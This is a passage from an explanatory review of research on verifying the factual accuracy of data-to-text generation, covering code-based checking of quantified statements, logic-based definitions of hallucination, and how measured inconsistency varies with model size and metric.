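A language model can instead write a program that checks the claim. To check that Orlando out-scored Detroit in the first half, the model writes a short function that adds each team's points from the first two quarters and compares the totals, 49 and 52. The computer then does the arithmetic, and a developer can read the code. Eurecom's program used queries in much the same way in 2021, but current language models can turn many more kinds of sentences into code.

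Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, tested this on claims with words such as "all", "no" and "most". Each of these words has an exact meaning. If *R* is the group a sentence is about and *S* is the set of things with the stated property, then

$$\text{most}(R, S) \iff |R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}|R|$$

For example, "Most of Orlando's starters scored more than 11 points" is true because four of the five did.

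The researchers used GPT-5.5 to create 100 tables on subjects such as health, sport and farming, each with 15 rows and five to ten columns. Four open models from 2024 and 2025 wrote 20 statements about each table. Each model then wrote a Python function to check each of its own statements. The model received the column headings but not the values, so that it had to write a general test rather than one fitted to particular numbers. Between 5 and 22 tables per model were excluded because the model failed to produce usable statements or code.

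People checked the statements for 30 tables per model, or 600 statements each. The code agreed with them on 91.2% of the 2,400 statements. Converting the paper's percentages into counts gives a fuller picture of how well the code detected errors:

| | Agreement | False statements | Caught by the code | True statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 262 | 230 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.7% | 148 | 144 | 46 |
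| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.0% | 46 | 44 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 97.5% | 21 | 20 | 14 |

Overall, the code caught 438 of 477 false statements, a recall of 92%, but it also rejected 172 true ones, so its precision was 72%. The best model had the highest agreement but the lowest precision, since 14 of the 34 statements its code rejected were true. High agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the statements are true, so it is a poor measure of how often a rejected statement is false.

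Some of the false alarms came from treating "most" as "all", which would make the sentence about Orlando's starters false because Victor Oladipo scored 11 points. Other functions rejected an "X or Y" statement whenever one half was untrue. In at least eight cases, the code reported no violations but still returned "false". A person reading the code or its explanation could see many of these mistakes, so a developer could review the rejected statements by hand. The statements that the code wrongly accepted are harder to find, but there were only 39.

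These tables were small and tidy, and each statement stood alone. A game report raises further problems:

- A model that sees only the headings may not be able to tell quarter scores from running scores, so its code might get the half-time total wrong and reject a true sentence.
- A query for "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" would return "true". To catch the Context error, the code would also have to check that Thomas played for the team in the previous sentence.
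- No query can settle whether a win was "emotional", or who plays whom next if the schedule is not in the data.

Using a separate model to write the checks could also help. In this study, each model wrote the code to check its own statements, so it might have repeated a misunderstanding in the code. The model that wrote the least accurate statements also wrote the least reliable checks, which exaggerated the differences between the models. GPT-OSS 120B was 48 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B when measured by the code, but 40 points more accurate when people judged the statements.

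### Defining errors by logic

Code can check a statement only once someone has decided what it means, and researchers don't agree on how to classify the ways a text can depart from its data. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, reviewed the existing classifications of hallucinations and omissions and proposed combining them on the basis of logic. The basic question in such an approach is whether one statement follows from another. For the record (Vučević, points, 25), there are several possibilities:

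| Sentence | Relation to the record |
|---|---|
| "Vučević scored 25 points" | Has the same content |
| "Vučević scored more than 20 points" | Follows from the record but is less informative |
| "Vučević scored 25 points, a season high" | Adds something that does not follow |
| "Vučević scored 24 points" | Contradicts the record |

This approach measures fidelity to the record, so the third sentence goes beyond the record even if the season high is real. It also treats omissions, which lose information, as the opposite of additions.

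Calò's doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (2026), was the first to apply a logic-based framework of this kind to real data-to-text tasks. This was feasible but "not straightforward". Human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the task, while language models showed some promise. Thomson and Reiter had avoided this problem with human labels by keeping their categories simple. Defining errors more exactly may therefore make human labels less reliable, and researchers need those labels to test automatic detectors.

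Calò also surveyed how other researchers use human annotators to evaluate hallucinations. Many papers leave out the annotation guidelines, the agreement between annotators, or who the annotators were and what they earned. Without these details, a reader can't judge how well agreement with human labels measures a detector's accuracy.

### Model size and the choice of metric

Automatic metrics make it possible to compare far more models than people could check by hand, but the conclusions then depend on the metrics. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, compared 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The title suggests that larger models make more errors, but the main result is the opposite. The researchers fitted this curve to the scores:

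$$F(x) = Ce^{\beta x} + D$$

*F* is the measured inconsistency, *x* is the size of the model in billions of parameters, and *C*, β and *D* are constants that depend on the case. The rate β was negative, between −1.8 and −0.6 where the fit was good, so inconsistency fell as models grew. If β is −1, the part of *F* above *D* shrinks to 37% of its starting value at one billion parameters and to 3% at 3.5 billion. Mahapatra and colleagues accordingly report that inconsistency falls rapidly up to about three or four billion parameters and changes little after that.

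The researchers fine-tuned every model on five collections of short texts. In the four collections with reported lengths, the texts average about 14 to 34 words. Four automatic metrics scored each text's consistency with its input from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted that score from 1 to measure inconsistency. They did no human check. Their statistical tests mostly favoured this curve over a power law, the form researchers usually find when they relate a model's general performance to its size.

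These tests show which curve fits the scores better, but they don't check whether the scores measure factual errors correctly. If a metric gave even perfect texts an average of only 0.85, the measured inconsistency would level off near 0.15 however accurate the models became, and *D* would describe the metric instead of the models. Scoring texts known to be correct would show how much of the plateau the metric causes.

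The results also varied with the metric and the way the models chose their words. For the BLOOM models on ViGGO, a set of short texts about video games, the exponential curve passed the goodness-of-fit test with AlignScore and QAFactEval but failed it with SummaC-Conv. The main results use sampling, in which a model picks each word partly at random. When the models were set to produce the most probable text, inconsistency rose with model size on ViGGO and on E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions. Mahapatra and colleagues suggest that larger models may overfit such narrow subjects, or that choosing the most probable words reinforces errors in the training data.

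In human judgements on a different task, accuracy kept rising above four billion parameters. Eida and colleagues' annotators accepted 56% of the statements written by Llama 3.1 8B and 75% of those by the 70-billion-parameter version. They accepted 92% of statements from GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters and 97% with 120 billion. Those statements required counting and comparing rows, which is harder than putting a few facts into a sentence, so both findings could be right. But the evidence for a plateau comes from short texts and automatic scores, so it gives developers little reason to assume that a four-billion-parameter model would report a basketball game as accurately as a larger one.
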